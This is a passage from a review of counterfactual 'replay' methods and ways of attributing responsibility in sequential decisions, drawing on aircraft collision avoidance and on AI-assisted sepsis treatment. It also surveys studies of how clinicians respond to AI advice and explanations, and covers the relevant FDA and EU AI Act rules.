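The invented encounter shows how this can happen. Without monotonicity, the lowest chance that holding would have prevented the collision fell from 0.75 to 0.375, and stability alone would not have raised it above 0.375. But monotonicity also excluded the SCM in which the other aircraft moves as recorded. If the same is true of the model Lally and colleagues used, some of the value their policy guarantees depends on an assumption that conflicts with how the second aircraft behaves. They note that the policies without the assumptions still have better worst cases than Gumbel-max, but −187 is not far from −221, and the figures come from different sets of records.

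In the second paper, the aircraft problem was one of the two in which Gumbel-max most clearly underestimated how many decisions would have to change. An investigator who relied on Gumbel-max might report that one different command would have been enough, when two would have been needed under another SCM.

Lally and colleagues also computed the exact lower limits instead of using their quick formula. This changed 0.9 per cent of the limits for possible transitions and raised the time from 10 seconds to 85. Gumbel-max needed 293 seconds. All three times are short for an investigation that lasts months, but speed would matter more for a realistic model of an encounter, which would have many more states.

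### Advice from a table

Airliners carry equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. ACAS X, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration as a successor to the widely used TCAS II, bases its advice on an MDP. The state includes the difference in height between the two aircraft, how fast each is climbing or descending, the time until they pass, and the advice already given. Each action is a piece of advice, such as to climb or descend.

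The designers attached a large penalty to a near-collision and much smaller penalties to giving an alert or reversing earlier advice. A computer solved the MDP in advance by dynamic programming and stored the expected penalty for each action in a large table. In flight, the equipment estimates the state about once a second, looks up the penalties and gives the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

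The research model broadly resembles this, but its reward increases with the distance between the aircraft and includes no penalty for unnecessary manoeuvres. A real system can't alert the crew whenever another aircraft appears, because crews who get too many needless warnings may stop trusting them. It also relies on a pilot to carry out its commands, and the pilot may respond late, climb too gently or decide not to follow them.

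After an incident, an engineer can look up the cost of every action in the recorded state, which shows why the system ranked one above another. As with the sepsis policy, this comparison does not show whether a different action would have changed the outcome.

Someone could apply Lally and colleagues' bounds to the MDP that the designers solved, since the designers chose its probabilities and so know them exactly. But those probabilities describe how aircraft might move in a typical encounter, so the bounds would be guaranteed for the design model and not for the two aircraft in the accident.

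### Replaying a real encounter

A replay of a real encounter would start from recorded tracks from flight recorders, radar or the position reports that aircraft broadcast. These are continuous measurements, so the investigator would have to either group them into levels or use an equation like the one Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez fitted to data from sepsis patients.

Suppose the crew followed advice to climb and gained 200 feet less than the model predicts. The investigator wants to know how far the aircraft would have descended if the advice had been to descend. If the climb fell short because the pilot responded slowly, the descent would probably have fallen short too, but if a downdraught was the cause, the aircraft would have descended further than predicted. The height record is the same in both cases, but the investigator could distinguish them using a recording of the pilot's control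 inputs. Flight recorders capture far more about why an aircraft moved than a hospital chart does about why a patient's blood pressure fell.

The other pilot's response is harder to replay. In the research model, the second aircraft does not respond to the first. But two airliners with collision avoidance equipment coordinate, so one crew gets advice to climb and the other to descend. Changing the advice to one aircraft would then change the advice to the other, and the second aircraft's recorded track would no longer reliably show how it would have flown.

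In July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The collision-avoidance equipment had advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew descended as advised, but the Tupolev's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend.

If the Tupolev's crew had climbed instead, the Boeing's crew would very probably still have descended, because their own equipment had issued an advisory to descend. The replay can therefore reasonably use the Boeing's recorded track, and the aircraft would have moved apart. The outcome is harder to predict if the equipment had advised the Boeing's crew to climb once the Tupolev was descending. It depends on how quickly they would have reversed a descent that had already begun, and the record contains no example of their doing so.

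Sensor errors add another source of noise. Some transponders report height only to the nearest 100 feet, and the equipment has to base its advice on these reports. The investigator therefore has to keep two versions of the encounter, one with the true positions and one with the positions the equipment received. If an aircraft had manoeuvred differently, the equipment would have received readings that nobody recorded, and these could have altered its later advice. Lally and colleagues' method assumes that the policy receives the exact state, so it cannot represent the difference between the two versions.

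## When a clinician and an agent share the decisions

At Überlingen, different advice to one crew could have changed what the other crew did. The same difficulty arises in a hospital where an AI proposes treatments for a sepsis patient and a clinician may override them. Suppose the AI proposed ventilation, the clinician accepted, and the patient died. A replay suggests that a vasopressor would probably have saved the patient. Some of that benefit might come from the drug itself, and the rest from the different treatments the AI and the clinician would have chosen afterwards.

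### Causes and contingencies

The but-for test that courts apply to malpractice claims fails when there is a backup. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so under the test Suzy's throw was not a cause. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) compare Suzy to a car's autopilot, Billy to the driver overseeing it, and the bottle to an injured pedestrian.

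Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of an "actual cause" for such cases. In the version from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), an action is a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome while certain other facts stayed as they were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. A cause also can't contain unnecessary parts. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show it is useful.

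Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extend actual causality to several parties who act over time, each with limited information. They object to holding an action fixed when it was a response to the action being changed. In their example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, and the victim dies from the poisoned wine. If we move the antidote to the wine and leave the poison there, the victim lives, so under Halpern's definition the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

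The but-for test has a different fault. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison the water, does so at the first, and would have done so at the second if the water had still been clean. Saving the victim requires changing what the assassin did both times. The test therefore counts the assassin's harmless inaction at the second chance as part of the cause.

The 2022 definition starts from a smallest set of actions whose change would have altered the outcome. An action in that set is part of the cause if the party taking it would have had the same information when acting. Otherwise it is a contingency, which also has to change but doesn't count as a cause. The first poisoning is therefore the cause, and the later inaction is a contingency. The bodyguard's choice is not in the set, because changing the assassin's choice alone would have saved the victim.

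Suppose a sepsis patient would have survived only if both the AI's treatment at step 3 and the clinician's at step 5 had been different. Because the change at step 3 would also have altered the patient's condition by step 5, when the clinician decided, the AI's choice counts as the cause and the clinician's as a contingency. This method tends to place causes early, since an early change usually alters what everyone sees later.

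### Dividing responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* assigns each cause a degree of responsibility. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's degree is 1, because any one of them could have changed the result by switching. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have had to switch before one supporter's vote could change the result, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. The degrees don't have to add up to 1.

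Blame also depends on what people knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10 each.

When several parties make many decisions, a party's degree is the number of its actions in the cause divided by the total number of actions in the cause and contingency. If there are several causes, the party's degree is the highest of these fractions. In the sepsis example, the AI's degree is 1/2 and the clinician's is 0.

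Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that this rewards bad intentions. An assassin who would have tried only once has a degree of 1, but one who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because the second attempt adds a contingency. They leave a party's own contingencies out of the count, which makes both degrees 1. They also take a weighted average over all the causes instead of using only one, and the analyst chooses the weights.

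The choice of weights can determine who is judged most responsible. In one test, a five-round card game between two teams of two ended in a draw, and the search found 19 combinations of cause and circumstances in which one team would have won. As the weighting included more detail about these combinations, most of the responsibility moved from one partner to the other.

In 50 six-round games, each with 12 team decisions, Halpern's definition usually labelled as causes at least two decisions that the new definition treats as contingencies. The but-for test's labels usually differed from the new definition's for at least three decisions. Switching to the new definition's labels changed the partners' degrees by a total of 50 to 112 per cent in the most affected games, depending on the method. These figures measure how much the definitions differ, and only the examples of the assassins support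 the view that the new one is right.

Finding every cause requires trying a very large number of combinations of alternative actions. Triantafyllou and Radanovic use a tree search that chooses a time, a party and an alternative action, and focuses mostly on branches that have looked promising. Once a set of changes alters the outcome, the search stops adding to it, because a larger set wouldn't be minimal. In ten-round games of Euchre, the search found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated moves, whereas an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion.

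Those results assume that the program is given the noise. When it had to infer the noise from the record, it averaged over ten samples, and more than three quarters of runs came within 0.25 of the correct degrees. An error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. More computing time could not always remove the error, because the record may not contain enough information about the noise.

### The effect that runs through the other party

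*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) measures the effects of actions instead of sorting actions into causes. The total counterfactual effect of a changed action is the chance of a good outcome in the replay minus the actual outcome, which counts as 0 if the patient died. A high total effect can mislead a reviewer judging the AI, because a different proposal might have helped only by prompting the clinician to act differently.

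To find the clinician's part, they compare three courses of events:

- In the first, the changed action replaces the recorded one, and both parties respond as they naturally would.
- The second is the record itself.
- In the third, the original action stays and the AI repeats its recorded decisions, but the clinician takes the later actions from the first course.

The clinician-specific effect is the outcome in the third course minus the outcome in the second.

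An older method, path-specific effects, uses only two courses. In one version, the AI's later decisions stay fixed while the clinician responds, but the patient's condition also changes. The result can include an effect attributed to the clinician even if the clinician never overrides the AI.

The experiments use an adapted version of Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator. The AI recommends one of eight treatments each round, and the clinician accepts it or chooses another. A trust setting determines how often the clinician overrides the AI, regardless of the patient's state. The AI was trained on altered probabilities that made antibiotics look more effective and vasopressors less effective than they were, so that the clinician would have reasons to disagree.

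They took 100 failed treatments at each trust setting and kept the 9,197 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. An alternative counted as successful if the patient would not have died at the recorded step, even if the patient might have died later. With trust at 0.6, nearly 40 per cent of the changes to the AI's actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. A reviewer who saw only the total effect would have credited the AI's alternative action with a benefit that the clinician's responses could have produced without it.

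The average clinician-specific effect fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and it reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. Path-specific effects stayed above zero even then. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore suggest that the clinician-specific effect could indicate how much a clinician trusts an AI. But computing it requires a model of the clinician's policy, which already includes how often the clinician overrides the AI.

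### Splitting one changed decision

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide an action's total effect between the later responses of the clinician and the AI and changes in the patient's state. In their example, the AI recommended mechanical ventilation at step 10, the clinician accepted, and the treatment failed. They estimate that treatment would have had a 0.82 probability of success if the clinician had overridden the AI and given a vasopressor instead.

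| Chance of success | Later decisions as recorded | Later decisions as they would have been after the vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation at step 10 | 0 | 0.374 |
| Vasopressor at step 10 | *x* | 0.82 |

The part that runs through later decisions is 0.374, the chance of success if both parties had acted as they would have after the vasopressor, but the patient had still received ventilation. The remaining 0.446 runs through the patient's state. It is what would be lost if the later decisions changed but the vasopressor never reached the patient. In general:

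total effect = effect through all parties' later decisions − reverse state-specific effect

The reverse effect is the change in outcome from undoing the new treatment but keeping the new later decisions. Here it is 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446, and subtracting it gives the state's part.

The formula does not use *x*, the chance of success if the patient had received the vasopressor but all later decisions had stayed as recorded. An equally valid split would credit *x* to the state and 0.82 − *x* to the later decisions. The two splits agree only if *x* is 0.446. If the vasopressor would have worked only with different follow-up treatment, *x* would be 0 and the second split would give the state no credit. The formula credits the state with any benefit that requires both the changed state and the changed later decisions, which is a convention rather than a finding about the patient.

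Next they divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. The two parties' separate effects don't generally add up to their joint effect, and in the experiments the discrepancy was as large as 95 per cent. So they use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each party adds when it is counted first and when it is counted second. The AI's later responses get the larger share.

Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that we might expect a clinician to foresee how a treatment will affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. On that view, the clinician would receive 73.5 per cent of the blame in this case. The AI's share of the effect would be about 0.22, and that of the clinician's later responses about 0.16. This proposal for dividing blame assumes that the clinician could have foreseen everything except the AI's responses.

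They also divide the state's part among time steps, according to how much knowing the noise at each step would reduce uncertainty about that part. In the example, step 13 accounts for almost all of it. But this score measures where the replay is uncertain, so a step at which the new treatment was sure to help would score zero, however much that step mattered.

The main experiment generated 600 failed treatments and kept 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. As trust rose, the clinician's share of the effect again fell to zero, while the AI's grew. The experiment also scored the time steps for 437 actions, and in most cases only a few steps had a substantial score.

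Another test shows that the path an effect takes depends on who acts directly. A language model told two simulated robots which objects to collect. Changing its instruction to one robot had the same total effect as changing that robot's choice of object. But the instruction's effect came entirely through the robots, while part of the effect of the robot's choice came through the environment. Similarly, if an AI only advises and the clinician gives every treatment, the AI's advice has an effect only through the clinician. The effect would split differently in a model where the AI's treatment goes ahead unless someone objects.

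### When the noise model is wrong

Even experimental data don't determine these effects. Triantafyllou and colleagues used the Gumbel-max SCM in their work on responsibility, but in the later papers they assume noise monotonicity. Each state and decision has its own independent noise number, and the possible values of that state or decision have a fixed order. Whatever the earlier states and decisions were, a higher noise number never leads to a value lower in the order. They prove that this assumption gives a single answer for each effect once someone has chosen the orders.

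This is the same as laying intervals end to end, which Oberst and Sontag had rejected because the answer depends on the order of the intervals, which we can't determine from data. Combinations of drugs are as hard to put in order as patients' conditions.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested wrong orders on a problem in which six agents move through a network and the true order is known. Some wrong orders caused large errors, but the reverse of the true order caused little error, as one would expect, because reversing an order only renumbers the noise.

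No true order is known for sepsis, so they repeated the experiments with five random orders, and did the same for the 2024 paper. The average patterns held each time. This is reassuring about the link with trust, but a clinician who never overrides the agent can't contribute under any order, and the split for one patient can change even when averages over thousands of actions stay the same.

An invented case shows how much one split can change with the choice of SCM. The AI's treatment left a patient short of oxygen. Fearing fluid on the lungs, the clinician gave a small volume of fluid, and the patient died. A different treatment would certainly have kept the oxygen normal, and the clinician would then have given a large volume. The table gives the chance of death under two SCMs that make the same predictions for every new patient.

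| Oxygen and fluid | New patient | This patient, if frailty is the only danger | This patient, if too little and too much fluid kill different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, small volume (recorded) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Low, large volume | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Normal, large volume | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

If frailty is the only danger, changing the AI's treatment would have saved the patient with probability 0.5, and the whole effect passes through the patient's state. If the two volumes kill different people, changing the treatment would certainly have saved the patient, and the whole effect passes through the clinician's response. Only the frailty model satisfies noise monotonicity. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using bounds instead of single estimates, but the parts may then no longer add up to the total. For this patient, the part that passes through the clinician could be anything from 0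 to 1.

The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful for real overrides, because a hidden confounder such as mottled skin would link the noise in the clinician's decision to the noise in the patient's outcome. *Agent-Specific Effects* leaves this problem to future work.

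## Whether such explanations help the people who read them

Triantafyllou and colleagues estimated that a vasopressor would have given one ventilated patient a 0.82 probability of successful treatment. A reviewer who reads this may judge the case better, or may only feel surer about it. Researchers have mostly evaluated such replays of a patient's illness by the reward that the changed policy earns in a model, which doesn't show whether the replays improve a reviewer's judgment. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which doctors treated sepsis patients with advice from an AI. Those doctors were choosing the next treatment rather than reviewing a death, and none of them saw a replay.

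### Sepsis doctors with advice from an AI

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 written cases. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, what the AI Clinician recommended, or that recommendation with an explanation. The explanation listed the measurements that had counted most towards the recommendation. It was not counterfactual, because it did not cover what another dose would do or what would have changed the recommendation.

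The recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed without it, compared with 85 when the explanation was added. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with and without the explanation, so the explanation had no measurable effect of its own. Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher followed the explained advice no more closely. Some commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Nobody knows the right dose for such patients, so the study measured how much the advice changed doctors' prescriptions, not whether it improved them.

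*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether doctors would catch dangerous AI advice. The researchers put 38 doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor prescribed for six patients, saw the AI's advice, and could then change the doses. The researchers had invented the advice, and for two patients they made it unsafe by setting a dose far too high or too low. They also asked whether the doctor would stop the advised dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

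Doctors would have stopped the AI's unsafe advice in 83 per cent of 76 trials and its safe advice in 29 per cent of 152. In about 13 trials, a doctor would have let an extreme dose through. The abstract gives 92 per cent for unsafe advice, but that figure also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion, while the 29 per cent for safe advice does not. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse argued for the AI's advice from a script, and two junior doctors gave in.

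Every doctor saw four explanations beside the advice. One was a sentence comparing the long-run reward the AI expected from its advice with the reward it expected from other actions. Another predicted how a change of dose would affect short-term mortality. Both are forecasts for any patient in that state, so they are interventional. The other two listed the five most important measurements and the three most influential training cases, and were neither interventional nor counterfactual.

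The study in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) can't show whether explanations helped, because all the doctors were given them. The paper's indirect evidence comes from eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 doctors. Their gaze settled on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. Their gaze settled on each explanation 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a study.

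This is weak evidence against explanations in general. For each patient, the researchers showed the same four explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe, which they list as a limitation. The doctors could therefore have learned little about what was wrong with a particular dose by reading the explanations more closely.

### Trying out another treatment

A more interactive display lets the doctor pick a treatment and see how similar patients fared on it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this and six other displays with 25 doctors training in intensive care, who thought aloud while making decisions in four difficult sepsis cases. This display's outcome figures compare different patients, so a hidden confounder such as mottled skin can distort them, and they are not counterfactual probabilities for the patient being treated.

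Merely naming a treatment led more doctors to consider it. For one patient, 12 of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Some doctors dropped a plan after learning that hardly anyone had chosen it before. The display made no recommendation when fewer than 10 of the 100 most similar patients had received a treatment, and one doctor complained that it "never really provided an answer". Another saw no difference in risk between treatments and concluded, "It sounds like you could have done anything here".

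*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment comparing ways of presenting such figures. The experiment randomly assigned 228 American intensive-care physicians to one of three forms of advice, all derived from death rates among similar patients. Each physician also decided one case without advice. Five specialists had scored every possible treatment beforehand, and a decision counted as optimal if they had given it the top score for that case.

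| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice produced significantly better or worse decisions than working unaided. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077). Decisions made with it were significantly better than those made with options to avoid, but not significantly better than those made with options to consider.

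The right-hand column shows that the advice was poor for these cases, which the researchers had chosen for their complexity. Physicians who saw a single recommendation still did far better than if they had followed it. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a doubtful recommendation made these physicians reconsider the case and then adjust the advice. When the advice was poor, physicians who chose a treatment one step away from it were much more likely to make an optimal decision than those who moved further away. But there were only six cases, so the best treatments may have been close to the poor advice by chance.

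### Changing the patient or changing the treatment

A state-changing explanation describes a difference in the patient that would have altered the policy's recommendation, such as a blood pressure 10 points higher. An action-changing explanation, such as a replay, describes what would have happened under a different treatment.

Researchers use the term "counterfactual explanation" in two ways. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025), which compares the two uses, suggests using causal models to check that a person could usefully act on an explanation that describes a change to the state.

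*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why that check matters. Its model predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. According to one explanation, a patient would have dropped out of the riskiest 5 per cent with a slower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less supplemental oxygen. Sicker patients get more oxygen, so a high setting raises the predicted risk. Turning the oxygen down would lower the predicted risk but could harm the patient. Clinicians are unlikely to make that mistake with oxygen, but it would be easier to make with an unfamiliar drug.

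Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and physicians counterfactual explanations for five invented patients, along with lists of how much each measurement contributed and if-then rules. All three kinds of explanation increased the clinicians' trust in the model and their sense that they understood it, and the lists of contributions had the strongest effects. All five patients were meant to be at high risk, so the study can't show whether any explanation would have made a clinician distrust a wrong score.

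Evidence from medical imaging is more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, found the most consistently positive results for counterfactual images and other explanations based on examples. In the strongest of these studies, with 118 participants, counterfactual images did better than two kinds of heat map on every measure, including trust and satisfaction. The results may differ from those for tables of vital signs because a reader can take in an altered X-ray at a glance. But trust and satisfaction are poor measures of benefit, since doctors' ratings in the sepsis experiments had no relation to what they did.

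The user studies of learned policies come from outside medicine. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) alters the picture in an arcade game until the computer player would make a different move. *RACCER* (2023) also changes the state, and its study compared the two methods with 153 people recruited online. People shown *RACCER*'s examples correctly predicted 76 per cent of the agent's actions. Predicting actions is a fair test of explanations that change the state, because they are about the policy, but a person could predict the actions correctly without knowing whether any of them was wise.

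In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai and colleagues (2023) tested a display that shows the outcome of the agent's chosen action beside the outcome of an alternative action. Some participants saw this display, some saw a breakdown of the rewards behind the agent's choice, and some saw both. Those who saw both understood the agent better than those who saw either one alone.

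*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) presents the method closest to the replays of patients. It starts from a failure and searches for several different sequences of actions that would have avoided it with few changes. Gajcin and Dusparic designed their user study, on simulated motorway driving, to test whether people could diagnose and correct the failure. They chose this test because earlier studies of prediction models had given ambiguous results, with some finding that counterfactuals increased false confidence.

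*Show Me How* (2025) also found signs of over-reliance, in a study of a chatbot that gave counterfactual advice on reducing the risk of heart disease. Among the 34 participants, newcomers to chatbots showed these signs, while those used to chatbots engaged with the advice more effectively.

### One story or a range

A replay of a death gives the reviewer a detailed alternative to imagine, and imagining alternatives changes how people assign blame. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, describes experiments in which people rated the acceptability of immoral acts at about 5 to 10 out of 100. After imagining circumstances that would justify the act, they rated it at about 45 to 50, without learning any new facts. Even 20 seconds of imagining had a large effect. In other experiments, once people could imagine how a harmful act that turned out well might have caused harm, they blamed the person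 as much as if it had turned out badly.

These people were judging everyday conduct, so the size of the effect in a hospital review is unknown. A replay in which the patient lives may make a reasonable decision look negligent to reviewers, and one in which the patient dies anyway may lead them to excuse a real lapse.

Replays can also lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. Even a replay with the right SCM uses the outcome, which the doctor did not know when making the decision, so a reviewer who saw only the replay might fault the doctor for what was the better choice at the time.

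One remedy is to show the reviewer each treatment's interventional probability alongside its counterfactual one. The panel in the October 2026 experiment similarly rated treatments on the information available at the time rather than on their outcomes, partly because, as Sivaraman and colleagues note, an outcome is hard to attribute to one decision in a long hospital stay.

A range would guard against false certainty about the SCM, but the sepsis experiments did not test how doctors interpret one. Nagendran and colleagues note that their AI gave a single dose with no bounds, and that doctors might have followed it more closely if they had seen how certain the recommendation was. The closest evidence is discouraging, because several physicians who saw options to consider disliked getting divergent advice. One called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

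Readers could also misunderstand a wide range. If the chance that another drug would have saved the patient lies between 0 and 100 per cent, a reader might take it to be about 50 per cent, or conclude, like the doctor who saw no difference in risk, that any treatment would have been as good. Neither conclusion follows, because the drug may have been certain to save the patient, and the records can't show whether it was.

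Lally and colleagues' sepsis charts pose a related problem, because all their replays come from one unfavourable model. A reader who counts the lines that return to normal will naturally take the result as the patient's chance of recovery, but it is a pessimistic figure. A second chart from a favourable model would show how much the result depends on the choice of model.

A reviewer might find two contrasting replays, each with a medical reason, easier to use than two numbers. In one, the patient was too frail for either dose; in the other, the recorded dose was too small and a larger one would have worked. The reviewer could check the notes for signs of either explanation. A study in the imaging review slightly supports this idea. Showing evidence both for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy, but the study had only 10 participants.

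Reviewers may also judge a replay better if they first write down their own view of the case, because they would then have something to compare it with. One doctor in the think-aloud study wanted to assess the patient before reading what the AI had found. Oberst and Sontag wanted doctors to reject replays that the chart contradicts, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that goes against an AI's suggestions. The doctors in the mock ward did reject most unsafe doses, but those doses were deliberately extreme, and an unrecorded tumour is harder to notice.

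### What medical regulators ask for

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from US regulation as a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the criteria. The fourth requires that the software enable a health professional to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. It does not require that the software be able to replay a case. Software that fails a criterion loses the exemption, but it is not illegal.

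The current official interpretation is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January to replace its 2022 guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA did not seek public comment and that the text never specifically mentions artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as promoting AI innovation.

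The FDA previously held that exempt software had to offer a list of treatments. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*, the agency now won't enforce its requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In the October 2026 experiment, doctors who saw several options did no better than those who saw one, so it gives no reason to think that a list protects doctors better.

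A learned sepsis policy may fall outside the exemption anyway. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption excludes software that analyses a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, which could describe a policy that reads bedside monitors. For software that does qualify, a state-changing explanation could help a doctor review the basis of the advice. A replay would help less, because it concerns how the patient responds rather than why the policy gave its advice. The eye-tracking results suggest that doctors who can review an explanation don't necessarily look at it more when the advice is dangerous.

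The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. Makers will also have to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, but only for listed uses, which exclude most medical devices. Where the right applies, the explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but it need not include what would have happened to the person under a different decision.
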